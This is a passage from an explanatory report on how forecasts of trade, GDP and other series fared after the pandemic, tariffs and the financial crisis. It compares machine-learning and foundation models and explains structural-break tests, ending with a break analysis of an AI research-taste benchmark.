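| 2020 | April 2019 | 3.0% | −5.3% | +8.3 |
| 2020 | October 2019 | 2.7% | −5.3% | +8.0 |
| 2020 | April 2020, optimistic scenario | −12.9% | −5.3% | −7.6 |
| 2020 | April 2020, pessimistic scenario | −32% | −5.3% | about −27 |
| 2020 | October 2020 | −9.2% | −5.3% | −3.9 |

The WTO cut its trade forecasts in October 2019, blaming trade tensions and a slowing world economy. It also warned that its 2020 forecast depended on a return to more normal trade relations, according to Freight News' *WTO lowers trade forecast as tensions unsettle global economy*. Even after this cut, trade growth in 2019 was 1.3 percentage points lower than the WTO had forecast with less than three months of the year left.

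The forecast errors changed sign during the pandemic. The forecasts made in 2019 were about 8 points too high, as expected for an unforeseen shock. Even the optimistic scenario issued six months later, with the pandemic under way, was 7.6 points too low.

VoxEU's *Trade and COVID-19* describes how WTO economists forecast trade in early 2020. They normally start from other forecasters' GDP figures, but these did not yet reflect the shutdowns, so they simulated restrictions lasting three months, six months or the whole year. GDP fell 5% below its baseline in the mildest case and 11% in the worst, while trade fell by 8% and 20%. For the published forecast, they fed these GDP figures into a time series model that normally does better over short periods. In this model, trade fell much further for each point of lost GDP, at a ratio close to the 4 to 6 seen in the 2008–09 financial crisis, compared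 with 2.1 in the simulation's worst case.

If the baseline was about 2.7% growth, as in the October forecast, the simulation's mildest case implies that trade would fall by about 5.5% in 2020, very close to the actual 5.3%. The match may be partly luck, because it also depends on the simulated fall in GDP. The economists did, however, have a reason to expect trade to fall less relative to GDP than in 2008–09. In that crisis, demand fell most for durable goods such as machinery, which countries trade heavily. The pandemic mainly hit services that countries trade little. But the economists also expected the pandemic to raise the cost of trading, which would make trade fall more relative to GDP. Using the last crisis as the obvious precedent seems to have made the forecast worse.

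The economists described the scenarios as explorations and warned that the outcome could easily fall outside their range. That warning was fair, but a reader who took 13% to 32% as a forecast range would have been misled about how bad the year could be.

The revisions also involved a judgement about how long the damage would last. The optimistic April scenario included a 21.3% rebound in 2021 (WTO, *Trade shows signs of rebound from COVID-19, recovery still uncertain*, 2020), while the October forecast for that year was 7.2% (UN Geneva, *Global trade amid COVID-19*, 2020). By March 2021 the WTO had an estimate of the actual fall in 2020 and expected 8.0% growth in 2021 (Chamber International, *World trade primed for strong but uneven recovery after COVID-19 pandemic shock*, 2021). These growth rates imply the following levels of trade, with 2019 set at 100.

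| Date of forecast | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020, optimistic scenario | 87.1 | 105.7 |
| October 2020 | 90.8 | 97.3 |
| March 2021 | 94.7 | 102.3 |

The April scenario greatly overstated the fall in 2020, but its level for 2021 was only about 3% above the WTO's March 2021 forecast. The October forecast was closer for 2020 but about 5% too low for 2021, because it assumed too much of the fall would last. This comparison is approximate because the March figure for 2021 was also a forecast.

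### The tariff year 2025

In 2025 the United States raised tariffs on most of its trading partners, and the WTO expected trade to suffer. It forecast growth for the year of 0.9% in August and 2.4% in October (WTO, *Global Trade Outlook and Statistics*, 2025). Trade actually grew by 4.6% (March 2026 edition), so the forecasts were too low by 3.7 and 2.2 percentage points, respectively.

The WTO gives several reasons for the tariffs' limited effect. The United States suspended many of them until August and granted numerous exemptions, and few other countries retaliated. American importers also bought early, mostly in the first quarter, to avoid the tariffs, and some Asian exporters found new customers in South America and Africa. A boom in AI investment raised demand for chips, servers and related goods, which contributed almost half of the year's growth in trade. Other goods contributed about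 2.4 points, still well above the 0.9% the WTO had forecast in August for all goods, so the AI boom alone does not explain the error.

The October forecast started from a baseline projection of 4.1%, which was only half a percentage point too low. Most of the error came from lowering that projection to the published figure of 2.4%.

In October 2025 the WTO also moved some of the expected damage into 2026, cutting its trade growth forecast for that year from 1.8% to 0.5%. Shipping Telegraph's *AI goods, frontloading lift world trade in 2025* (2025) reported that some of the effects projected in April would come later because the higher tariffs took effect only in August. The WTO then raised its 2026 forecast to 1.9% in March 2026 and to 3.9% in October, well above the 2.4% growth in its March scenario where AI spending stayed strong.

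AP's *WTO raises merchandise trade growth forecast to 3.9%* (2026) quotes the WTO's chief economist, Robert Staiger, as saying that his team had expected growth in AI-related goods to moderate after a strong 2025 and as the market became saturated. Instead, the value of trade in these goods grew by 67% year on year in the first half of 2026, after growing by 16% in 2024 and 31% in 2025. It is too early to tell whether this is a lasting slope shift. CNA's *WTO hikes 2026 trade growth forecast on AI boom* (2026) reports Staiger's warning that a slowdown in AI investment could slow trade too.

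The 2026 war in the Middle East also did less damage to world trade than the WTO had feared. In the first half of the year, the region's exports of liquefied natural gas fell by 47% and its crude oil exports by nearly a quarter. Other suppliers filled much of the gap, so world exports fell by only about 1% for gas and 6% for oil. The shock was therefore far larger for forecasts of the region's exports than for forecasts of the world total.

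There is less evidence on trade shocks than on the pandemic. Few studies compare the accuracy of forecasting models before and after Brexit or the American and Chinese tariffs of 2018–19. The WTO's forecasts can be checked against only one outcome a year, which also reflects other events. They were too high in 2019 and too low in 2025, so they don't show that forecasters generally overestimate or underestimate the harm from tariffs. They are even less informative about newer measures such as export controls on AI chips, which restrict particular goods.

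### Recessions and the financial crisis

Forecasters have far more experience of recessions than of pandemics or tariff wars, yet they rarely predict them. In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, An, Jalles and Loungani (2018) examined forecasts of annual GDP growth in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. They counted each year of falling output as a recession, which gave 153 recessions and 1,153 other years. The next table uses the average of private forecasters' predictions.

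| Date of forecast | Recessions forecast, out of 153 | Average error in recession years | False alarms, out of 1,153 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 5.9 points too high | 8 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 4.8 points too high | 18 |
| April of the same year | 84 | 2.0 points too high | 27 |
| October of the same year | 118 | 0.4 points too high | 33 |

Forecasters usually began to lower their predictions around the middle of the year before a recession, but by too little at a time. In January 2008, they predicted that the US economy would grow by about 3% in 2009, and they lowered this in many steps over two years to the actual figure of about −3%. International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts had almost the same errors as the private ones.

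The pattern is consistent with forecasts being pulled towards an old mean. An and colleagues found that forecasters also miss booms, which they define as years when a country's growth is more than one standard deviation above its average. Even in December of a boom year, the forecasts were about 1.5 points too low. An and colleagues lean towards the view that forecasters lack the information or the models to predict large swings, because fear of the reputational harm from a false alarm might explain the missed recessions but would not explain the missed booms.

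To check whether crises were to blame for the errors, the study also left out recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis. The errors hardly changed. This check does not single out banking crises, so it gives little evidence on whether a crisis like that of 2008 is harder to forecast than an ordinary recession.

In a VoxEU column, Ahir and Loungani counted 62 recessions in 2008–09, none of which forecasters had predicted by late in the previous year. After the crisis, forecasters sometimes predicted recessions that did not happen. In September 2009, they expected eight countries to be in recession in 2010, but only three were. They then failed to predict most of the recessions of 2011–12.

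According to Morningstar's *Can Economists Help Investors Avoid Recessions?*, a longer record of surveys shows that American economists wrongly predicted a recession only in 1988 and 2022, but were usually late to call the recessions that did occur.

Statistical methods may be able to make better use of past recessions. OECD (2025) describes an algorithm called Doombot, which tests many combinations of economic indicators for each country. It keeps the equations that fit well and make economic sense, then averages their predictions. Averaging improved its out-of-sample results. Such a method can work only if the same warning signs recur, which is more likely before a financial crisis than before a pandemic.

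By the end of a recession year, the growth forecast for that year is nearly right. Forecasts suffer lasting damage if forecasters then assume that the economy will return to its old path. World goods trade never returned to its pre-2008 trend, according to the WTO economists' VoxEU article. Trade often grew more than twice as fast as GDP in the 1990s, but after the crisis the ratio of trade growth to GDP growth fell below its long-term average of about 1.4.

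If GDP grows by 3% a year, trade grows by 6% a year when the ratio of trade growth to GDP growth is 2, and by 4.2% when it is 1.4. A forecaster who kept using 2 after the ratio fell to 1.4 would overestimate the level of trade by about 9% after five years and 19% after ten. The OBR made a similar error when it repeatedly forecast that British productivity growth would return to its pre-2008 rate.

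The financial crisis may not have caused all of the slowdown in trade. Trade had grown earlier partly because China, India and the formerly planned economies of Europe opened up, and because countries agreed to lower trade barriers. Much of this could happen only once, so growth would probably have slowed even without the crisis. A forecaster who blamed the crisis alone might have expected trade to return to its old trend once the recession ended.

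### Comparing the shocks

The next table brings the cases together. For tourism and electricity, "before" and "after" refer to the periods before and after the shock began. For trade and GDP, which have a single outcome each year, they refer to forecasts made before and after the shock began. Trade and GDP errors are in percentage points of annual growth. A dash means all the forecasts were made after the tariffs began.

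| Shock | Series | Error before | Error after | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Portuguese regional tourism | Stable seasonal pattern | All methods broke down | Change was temporary |
| First lockdown, 2020 | French electricity demand | 1.4% | 4.8%, then 3.1% | Demand came close to its old level soon after restrictions ended |
| Pandemic | World goods trade, 2020 | 8.0 too high | At least 7.6 too low, then 3.9 too low | In March 2021 the WTO expected trade to be below its old trend in 2022 |
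| Tariffs, 2018–19 | World goods trade, 2019 | – | 2.7 too high, then 1.3 too high | Unclear, because the pandemic followed |
| Tariffs, 2025 | World goods trade, 2025 | – | 3.7 too low, then 2.2 too low | No fall in the annual total |
| Financial crisis | US GDP growth, 2009 | About 6 too high | Close to zero by the end of 2009 | Two years of revisions |
| Financial crisis | World goods trade | Pre-2008 trend | Growth stayed below that trend | Never returned to the old trend |

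The pandemic did the most damage to forecasts up to a year ahead. It was very large, it changed weekly and seasonal patterns, and the data contained no good precedent. The financial crisis did more damage to forecasts several years ahead, because growth in trade and in British productivity did not return to its old rate. The tariff shocks rank last, but their position is less certain. Forecast errors were smaller than in the pandemic year, which may be partly because gains elsewhere offset losses in one country's trade. Errors for a single port or industry could have been much larger.

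The ranking is rough because a 4.8% error in a day-ahead forecast of electricity demand and an 8-point error in a year-ahead forecast of trade growth are not on the same scale. It also compares only particular forecasts of particular series, so it does not show that every pandemic damages forecasts more than every tariff war.

The right response to a shock also depends on the forecast horizon, because whether the change is permanent matters far more for the next year than for the next day. During the French lockdown, adjusting to the lower demand improved short-term forecasts, since demand would probably still be low the next day. In the first month, the best self-adjusting model had an error of 2.7%, against 4.8% for the standard model. The year-ahead model also adjusted to the lower demand, and its forecasts were too low for months after the lockdown ended.

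## How machine-learning forecasts fare after a shock

Machine-learning models can find curved or conditional relationships that a straight line misses, which helps as long as new data resemble the old. After a shock, accuracy depends heavily on how a model behaves outside the range of its training data (the data in the estimation window). Some models cannot forecast anything more extreme than the outcomes in that window. Others can, but some of them predicted collapses in 2020 that did not happen.

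### The limits of tree models

A regression tree sorts past observations into groups using yes-or-no questions about the inputs, chosen so that the outcomes within each group are as similar as possible. To make a forecast, it finds the group that matches the new inputs and returns that group's average outcome. The forecast cannot fall outside the range of past outcomes, because an average lies between the lowest and highest values in the group. A random forest averages the forecasts of hundreds of trees, each fitted to a random part of the data, so its forecasts cannot fall outside that range either.

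Suppose a hypothetical factory has five months of data on orders and employment:

| Change in orders | Change in employment |
|---|---|
| −6% | −3% |
| −4% | −2% |
| 0% | 0% |
| +2% | +1% |
| +4% | +2% |

The best single split separates the two months of falling orders from the other three. Employment changes by an average of −2.5% in the first group and +1% in the second. On a straight line through the same points, employment changes by half as much as orders.

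A lockdown now cuts orders by 40%. The tree forecasts a 2.5% fall in employment, and even a tree that put every month in its own group would forecast only a 3% fall. The line forecasts a 20% fall. If the factory lays off staff in proportion to orders, the line is right and the tree is 17.5 points out. But if the government pays the wages of idle staff and employment falls by 3%, the tree is half a point out and the line is 17 points out.

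A tree whose only input is time cannot continue a trend, because it forecasts the average of its last group for every future date. Forecasters usually get around this by forecasting growth rates instead of levels, but the same limit then applies to growth rates. If a series has always grown by 1.5 to 2.5 doublings a year and a slope shift raises this to 3.5, a random forest cannot forecast the new rate until its training data include some months of it. Boosted trees, which add up many trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, cannot continue a trend either, because every tree in the sum is flat beyond the last data point.

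A macroeconomic random forest avoids the limit by fitting a small linear equation within each group instead of taking an average. Neural networks and kernel ridge regression also have no fixed limit. Kernel ridge regression combines past outcomes with weights that depend on how similar past conditions were to current ones. A common formula for similarity is exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two sets of inputs and σ is a number the forecaster tunes. When current conditions are far from all past data, every similarity is close to zero, so the forecast settles at a constant. With this formula, the model can forecast values outside the range of past outcomes, but it won't keep following a trend as conditions move far from the past data.

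### British data in 2020

Goulet Coulombe, Marcellino and Stevanović (2021), in *Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?*, tested 20 models on 12 British economic series, including employment, hours worked and several price indices. The available predictors were 112 monthly British indicators and 19 American ones, starting in 1998. The researchers re-estimated each model every month from January 2008 to late 2020 and forecast one, two and three months ahead.

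The benchmark was an autoregression, which forecasts a series from its own recent values. The next table shows each model's mean squared error for hours worked, divided by the benchmark's, so a value below one means the model forecast more accurately than the benchmark. The macroeconomic random forest is the version whose linear equations include two broad economic indicators.

| Model | 1 month ahead, 2008–19 | 1 month ahead, 2008–20 | 3 months ahead, 2008–20 |
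|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.90 | 1.33 | 1.03 |
| Boosted trees | 0.92 | 1.41 | 0.94 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.98 | 1.47 | 0.95 |
| Neural network | 0.90 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Ridge regression (linear) | 0.96 | 1.66 | 0.93 |
| Macroeconomic random forest | 0.91 | 0.72 | 4.61 |

Up to 2019, all six models forecast more accurately than the autoregression one month ahead. When nine months of 2020 were added, five of them did worse than it. Hours worked fell and rebounded by far more than ever before, and the linear equations in the macroeconomic random forest let it extrapolate to follow these swings. Three months ahead, however, its typical error was about twice the autoregression's. Ridge regression, kernel ridge regression and the neural network can also extrapolate, but with 2020 included, all three were less accurate than the autoregression one month ahead.

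Employment barely fell, because the government supported jobs, but a version of ridge regression forecast a collapse. A random forest that used moving averages of its inputs gave the best forecasts two and three months ahead. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues note that the limit on how far tree forecasts can go can guard against implausible values.

The worst failures were in forecasts of housing prices, as measured in the retail price index. In 2020, the macroeconomic random forest from the table had a mean squared error 106 times the benchmark's one month ahead, so its typical error was about ten times as large. The ratio of squared errors was 59 for ridge regression and 10 for the ordinary random forest. The only recession in the training data was that of 2008–09, when economic activity and housing prices fell together. Most models with many indicators therefore predicted a collapse in housing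 prices when the lockdown came. A macroeconomic random forest whose linear equations used only past housing prices had about half the benchmark's squared error one month ahead, but nearly eight times the benchmark's three months ahead.

A forecaster could not have picked the right model from past results. From 2008 to 2019, the best model for housing prices one month ahead was a form of lasso, a linear method that drops weak predictors. Its squared error was 0.32 times the benchmark's over that period, but 17 times the benchmark's in 2020. Its earlier lead came from the financial crisis, and from 2011 to 2019 it did worse than the benchmark. The pandemic sample is short, and Goulet Coulombe and colleagues advise caution in interpreting it.

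### China's GDP in two crises

The shock of 2020 also pushed Chinese growth outside its past range. *Machine Learning for Economic Forecasting* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses about 20 indicators, such as industrial output, retail sales and freight, to estimate GDP growth in the current quarter. This is easier than forecasting a year ahead, because some indicators already reflect the shock. The table gives the root mean squared error in percentage points of annual growth.

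| Forecast | 2008–10 | 2014–19 | 2020–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the machine-learning models | 0.36 | 0.19 | 2.35 |
| Boosted trees | 0.39 | 0.17 | 1.99 |
| Random forest | 0.62 | 0.19 | 2.28 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 1.61 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| Average of surveyed economists | – | 0.17 | 0.51 |

The models forecast the direction of change correctly in both crises, but their forecasts of its size were much more accurate in 2008–10 than in 2020–22. In the first quarter of 2020, growth fell from 5.8% to −6.9%, far below anything in the training data, so tree models could not have forecast it. Kernel ridge regression had less than half the error of most tree models in 2020–22, but it was less accurate than a plain autoregression in 2008–10.

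The range limit cannot explain all the errors, because a boosted model built from linear equations instead of trees had a larger error in 2020–22 (2.57) than the random forest. Yang and colleagues point out that the financial crisis cut demand for Chinese exports, whereas the lockdowns stopped activity directly, so data from the first crisis were little help in forecasting the second.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the models added anything to the economists' forecasts by estimating the best weight to give each of several model averages when combining them with the survey. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the weight was statistically indistinguishable from zero, though a small contribution would have been hard to detect with about 30 quarters of data. Because the economists knew which cities were closed, the result supports using people's knowledge of an unprecedented event, but it does not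 show that economists forecast shocks well in advance.

Averaging the models gave some protection against picking the wrong one. An average that gave more weight to models with small errors over the previous four quarters had an error of 0.48 in 2008–10 and 1.42 in 2020–22. It was never the best method, but it avoided the worst results in both crises.

### Foundation models during the pandemic

*Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models* (Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga, 2025) tested three families of time-series foundation models, which can forecast a new series without being fitted to it, on New Zealand's economic growth. Each model repeatedly forecast the next quarter's annual growth rate from only the past values of the series, over the period 1999 to 2024. The next table gives root mean squared errors, in percentage points, for goods-producing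 industries, which had the largest swings.

| Model | 2017–19 | 2020–22 | 2023 to September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive forecast (last value) | 1.5 | 14.5 | 2.2 |
| ARIMA, a standard statistical model | 1.3 | 11.0 | 5.2 |
| TimeGPT (Nixtla) | 1.4 | 12.2 | 5.0 |
| Chronos, small version (Amazon) | 1.5 | 10.3 | 2.5 |
| Moirai, base version (Salesforce) | 0.4 | 3.8 | 0.7 |

Jetwiriyanon and colleagues conclude that Moirai and Chronos held up best in the pandemic and that TimeGPT did poorly. Moirai's errors were by far the smallest, but they grew about ninefold, much like those of the naive forecast, so most of Moirai's advantage in 2020–22 predated the pandemic. The case for Chronos is weaker. Its pandemic errors were not significantly smaller than those of the naive forecast or ARIMA in any of the four series, although 12 quarters are enough to detect only a large difference.

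Even the better foundation models overshot just after the shock and then took several quarters to return to their usual accuracy. Across 200 randomly chosen periods, Moirai's error rose faster with the volatility of growth in its large version than in its base version.

Foundation models did less well in a broader test, *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026), which compared six of them with established econometric methods on 120 monthly American series. From 1985 to 2019, only Moirai, Chronos and Google's TimesFM were competitive with a simple autoregression. Their median errors one month ahead ranged from 4% below the autoregression's to 1% above. On its worst series, TimesFM's error was 48% larger than the autoregression's, compared with 16% for a Bayesian vector autoregression, a standard method that forecasts many series together.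 Lag-Llama's error on its worst series was seven times the autoregression's.

From 2020 to 2022, the foundation models did relatively better, which Carriero and colleagues take as a sign that these models may handle structural breaks well. Newer versions have also improved. In the 1985–2019 test, Chronos-2 had a lower median error than both leading econometric methods at every forecast horizon compared, and Moirai's worst error one month ahead fell from 44% to 7% above the autoregression's.

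Combining the two approaches gave the most reliable results. Carriero and colleagues used a foundation model to predict the errors in the Bayesian model's forecasts. This cut TimesFM's worst error one month ahead from 48% above the autoregression's to 15% above it. The gains were largest one month ahead, when the two kinds of model tended to do badly on different series. By six months ahead, they mostly did badly on the same ones.

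### Whether the models had already seen the pandemic

Foundation models are difficult to test truly out of sample, because their developers chose the training data and usually did not record the dates of observations in a way that lets others cut the data off at, say, December 2019. A model released in 2024 may have been trained on the 2020 figures that a researcher asks it to "forecast". Carriero and colleagues report that the listed training data of several models, including Moirai, contain many of the American series that they used in their test. Jetwiriyanon and colleagues acknowledge that their New Zealand series may also have been in the training data.

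Leaving the test series out of the training data would not fully solve the problem. A model trained on 2020 data for electricity demand, air travel or another country's GDP may still have learned that a sudden collapse in 2020 was followed by a quick rebound, which no forecaster knew in April 2020.

Carriero and colleagues estimated how much such hindsight could improve forecasts by re-estimating the econometric models on all the data up to December 2022 and using them to "forecast" 1985 to 2019 again. These models then beat the autoregression on most series and clearly outperformed the foundation models, although the two groups had been about equal without the later data. Estimating the coefficients with later data was enough to change the ranking, even though the econometric models had not memorised any outcomes.

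The experiment makes a narrow win for the foundation models hard to interpret, although it does not measure how much they gained from their own hindsight. The New Zealand results need particular caution. Moirai's error there before the pandemic was about a quarter of the naive forecast's, whereas an earlier version of Moirai barely matched a simple autoregression on American data one month ahead. Moirai also had a smaller error than two of the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's own models, which use hundreds of indicators, although the difference was not statistically significant. Leaked data could explain results this good, but so could differences between the two tests, such as the use of annual growth rates in New Zealand.

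A clean test would use only data from after a model's training ended. The 2025 tariffs could provide one for models released in 2024, but perhaps not for versions released in 2026, whose training data may include that period. The newer versions of Chronos and Moirai have the same problem in the 1985–2019 comparison, so part of their improvement could also come from training on data from the test period.

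### Crisis data in later forecasts

Once a crisis is over, its data stay in the estimation window and can distort later forecasts. Suppose a company's revenue normally grows by about 2% a quarter, with small random variations. In one quarter it falls by 30%, and in the next it rises by 48.6%, back to its old path. A forecaster then fits an autoregression to 20 quarters that include these two. The result is roughly

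next quarter's growth = 4.1% − 0.47 × this quarter's growth

After a normal quarter, the model forecasts growth of 3.1% instead of 2%. If revenue later falls by 5% in an ordinary downturn, it forecasts a 6.4% rebound, because the only large fall in its data was followed by a large rise. Almost all the variation the model uses to estimate the relationship comes from two of the 20 quarters, which also make the forecast range far too wide for normal times.

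Company accounts are especially vulnerable to this problem because each company's record is short. In *Forecasting Company Fundamentals*, Divo, Endress and colleagues (2024) compared 24 models on the quarterly accounts of 2,578 companies, using less than two decades of data. They note that the pandemic transformed many sectors, such as tourism, at least temporarily. Deep-learning models (neural networks with many layers) were more accurate overall than classical models and about as accurate as human analysts.

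To handle changes in level, Divo and colleagues rescaled each series in many of their models by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This mostly improved the forecasts, and it keeps the inputs in a similar range when a company doubles in size. But a crisis distorts the mean and standard deviation. If revenue is 100 in seven quarters and 40 in one, the mean is 92.5 and the standard deviation is about 20. A normal quarter of 100 is then above average, and a model that has learned that weaker quarters tend to follow above-average ones will forecast a decline.

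The British housing forecasts are the clearest real case, since data from the 2008–09 recession distorted most of the models' predictions 11 years later. The New Zealand results fit the same pattern. In 2023–24, ARIMA's error was more than twice that of a naive forecast, which uses only the latest value and so is unaffected by earlier crisis data. In China, the random forest's error was 2.30 in 2023, no lower than during the pandemic, although four quarters are too few to establish the cause.

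Tree models can limit how much crisis months distort forecasts by putting them in a separate group, so that they affect only forecasts made in similar conditions. Forecasters can also leave crisis months out of the estimation window, but this removes the model's only evidence about what happens in a crisis.

### Do flexible models adapt faster?

A flexible model can adapt to a break by responding differently to new inputs or by re-estimating its parameters on new data. Responding to new inputs doesn't require a long record of data from after the break. The macroeconomic random forest adapted this way with hours worked in 2020, and a foundation model does so whenever its input includes the latest values. But the response depends on patterns the model has already learned, which may be wrong for the new situation, as with British housing prices.

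Re-estimating a model can correct a wrong pattern, but the data it needs do not yet exist just after a break. By a rough count, the neural network in the British study had more than 6,000 weights to estimate from about 270 months of data, and only the last few months came after the pandemic began. Keeping the weights small can prevent some overfitting, but it cannot make up for the lack of data from after the break.

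For British housing prices, one macroeconomic random forest outperformed its benchmark only after some years of post-break data had accumulated. The model, which used only past housing prices in its linear equations, found a lasting shift in their average growth after 2008. From 2011 to 2019, its squared error one month ahead was 71% lower than the benchmark's. Over 2008–19 as a whole, however, its error was 22% higher, so it must have done much worse than the benchmark in 2008–10. Someone choosing a model in 2010 would probably have rejected it.

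Jetwiriyanon and colleagues found that, in New Zealand, foundation models recovered from the pandemic faster than classical ones. In goods-producing industries, the foundation models Chronos and Moirai recovered faster than ARIMA but not faster than the naive forecast. By 2023–24, the naive forecast's error was about 1.5 times its pre-pandemic level, compared with 1.7 times for Chronos and Moirai and almost four times for ARIMA.

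The evidence therefore favours flexible models mainly where new data arrive quickly. The self-adjusting models of French electricity demand improved within the first month of lockdown because they received new figures every day. A quarterly series adds only four observations a year, so a model with many parameters may still be adjusting to one break when the next arrives. Pooling data from thousands of companies provides more examples of how different businesses respond to a crisis, but if they all went through the same pandemic, the data provide little evidence about how the next crisis will differ.

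## Testing whether a trend has changed

A run of forecast errors in one direction can come from a structural break or from chance. Break tests measure how often chance alone would produce a pattern as strong as the one in the data. The right test depends mainly on whether the forecaster knows when the change might have happened.

### A known date

Suppose a tariff takes effect at the hypothetical port after month 5. Traffic, in thousands of containers, was:

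| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 93 | 94 | 95 | 99 | 100 | 101 | 99 | 100 | 101 | 99 |

The economist Gregory Chow proposed a test for this situation in 1960. The forecaster fits one line to all the data, then separate lines to the months before and after the tariff. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test checks whether they fit better by more than chance would explain. If S is the sum of squared residuals (the gaps between the data and the line) for the single line, S₁ and S₂ are the sums for the two separate lines, n is the number of observations and k is the number of parameters per line, then

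F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / k] / [(S₁ + S₂) / (n − 2k)]

For the port, S is 28.5. The line for the first five months rises by 1.9 a month and has S₁ = 2.7, while the line for the last five falls by 0.2 a month and has S₂ = 3.6. With k = 2 and n = 10, F is (22.2/2) / (6.3/6), or about 10.6.

If the trend had not changed, F would exceed 5.14, the 5% critical value, only 5% of the time. It would be 10.6 or higher about 1% of the time (a p-value of about 0.01), so the forecaster's F of 10.6 is good evidence of a break.

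This calculation assumes that one month's error is unrelated to the next month's. Farmer and Lafond found that years when technology costs fall unusually fast tend to follow one another, and a run of such years can look like a steeper trend. The calculation also assumes that the break date was chosen without looking at the data. A forecaster who picks month 5 because the graph seems to bend there cannot use the ordinary critical value.

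### Searching for the date

Without a known date, the forecaster can calculate F for every possible date and take the largest. For the port, requiring at least three months on each side leaves five candidates:

| Last month before the break | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 14.7 | 10.2 | 10.6 | 11.8 | 3.1 |

The largest F statistic comes two months before the tariff because the first three values happen to lie exactly on a line. A search for the break date can therefore pick the wrong one even when there was a real break.

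Searching for a break date also makes a false alarm more likely. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time. The rate for a search is lower because F values for neighbouring dates use mostly the same data, but it is still well above 5%. The largest F therefore needs a higher critical value.

For long series, econometricians use published tables of critical values made for such searches. For short ones, they can fit a single line, shuffle its residuals to create thousands of artificial series with no break, and search each series in the same way. The 5% critical value is the F statistic that only 5% of these series exceed.

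Analysts usually exclude the first and last 15% of dates as possible break dates, because a line fitted to a few points is unreliable. In *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*, Van Norden (2010) simulated series with no break and ran a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. With 652 months of data, the actual rate was 5.9% when he excluded 15% of dates at each end and 8.6% when he excluded only 5%. With 120 months, it was about 9% even when he excluded 20%.

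Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, searched for a break to within 5% of the end of a series on American manufacturing productivity and found one with a p-value of 0.16%. Van Norden's simulation gave a p-value of 0.97%, about six times as high but still strong evidence of a break.

Tests that exclude the latest dates miss the most recent breaks, which are the ones forecasters most want to find. To look for these, van Norden used an end-of-sample test, which compares the latest residuals with those from earlier stretches of the same length. Its false-alarm rate was close to 5% for breaks up to a year before the end of the data. However, a rise in the series' variance can also trigger the test, even if the trend has not changed.

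### Several breaks, or none

A long series may have more than one break. The standard method, developed by Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron, finds the dates that give the smallest total of squared residuals for one break, then for two, and so on. The analyst keeps adding breaks while each one improves the fit by more than chance would explain. The method also gives a range for each break date, but Altansukh and Osborn (2021), in *Using structural break inference for forecasting time series*, warn that in many cases these ranges contain the true date much less often than stated.

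The method assumes that trends change suddenly. Van Norden notes that it has detected surprisingly few breaks in countries' productivity growth, which could mean that growth rates drift gradually instead.

An alternative is to compare one line with two using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters:

BIC = n ln(S/n) + p ln(n)

Here S is the model's sum of squared residuals and p is its number of parameters. The model with the lower BIC is preferred. For the port, that is the model with two lines and a break after month 5, which scores 4.6, compared with 15.1 for a single line. Epoch AI has compared curves for AI capability data in a similar way.

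If the forecaster searched for the break date, the date should count as a parameter too. Even then, BIC's penalty can be too small, because a date chosen from many candidates can fit more noise than an ordinary parameter.

### Whether forecasts have become worse

The tests described so far look for a change in the trend, but a forecaster may care more about whether the forecasts are still accurate. Giacomini and Rossi's *Detecting and predicting forecast breakdowns* defines a breakdown as out-of-sample performance that is significantly worse than performance on the data used to fit the model.

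Their test subtracts the average squared error in the estimation window from each later squared error, then checks whether the average difference is too far above zero to be due to chance. At the port, a line fitted to months 1 to 5 has an average squared error of 0.5 over those months and 42 when extended to months 6 to 10. Five forecasts are too few for a reliable p-value, but the difference is large enough to suspect that the trend has changed.

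The test works for any forecasting model, including a neural network with no slope to test. But it doesn't identify the cause of a breakdown. The trend may have changed, the series may have become more variable, or the model may have overfitted the earlier data.

### A break in AI research taste

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) looked for a break in a measure of AI models' research taste, or how well they choose problems, design experiments and interpret results. The eight tasks cover only experiment design and interpretation. The tested model proposes experiments in AI research, and the same coding agent runs them for every model, using up to 40 hours of computing on a single H100 chip. Human experts attempted the tasks under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each task is the baseline.

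The main score is the compute multiplier, which is the amount of computing the expert needs to reach a result divided by the amount the model needs to reach the same result. If the expert needs 20 hours to reach a result that the model reaches in 10, the model's multiplier is 2. If the model takes all 40 hours to reach what the expert had after 10, its multiplier is 0.25. GPT-4 (2023) averaged 0.03, and Opus 5.5 (2026) averaged 2.30.

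Jaffe and Sherburn fitted trends to the logarithms of these scores for 17 models that were at the frontier when released. They calculated F at each release date that left at least three models on either side. The largest value, 26.5, was for 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Fewer than one in 1,000 simulated series without a break had an F that large. The multiplier's doubling time fell from 14.0 months before the break to 3.0 months after it.

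Each side of the break needs at least three models because a line fits any two points exactly, leaving no residuals however noisy the scores are. Three models can still line up by chance, as the port's first three months did. The minimum also prevents the search from finding a break that affects only the two newest models.

The 95% interval for the new doubling time runs from 1.7 to 5.0 months. To calculate it, Jaffe and Sherburn randomly resampled the tasks and each model's attempts at them 1,000 times. They searched for the break again each time, because moving the date by a model or two changes which scores determine the new slope. The break fell on 11 December in only 48% of resamples and on the release of GPT-5.4 in another 20%. Fixing the date at 11 December would have narrowed the interval to 2.3–4.8 months and understated the uncertainty.

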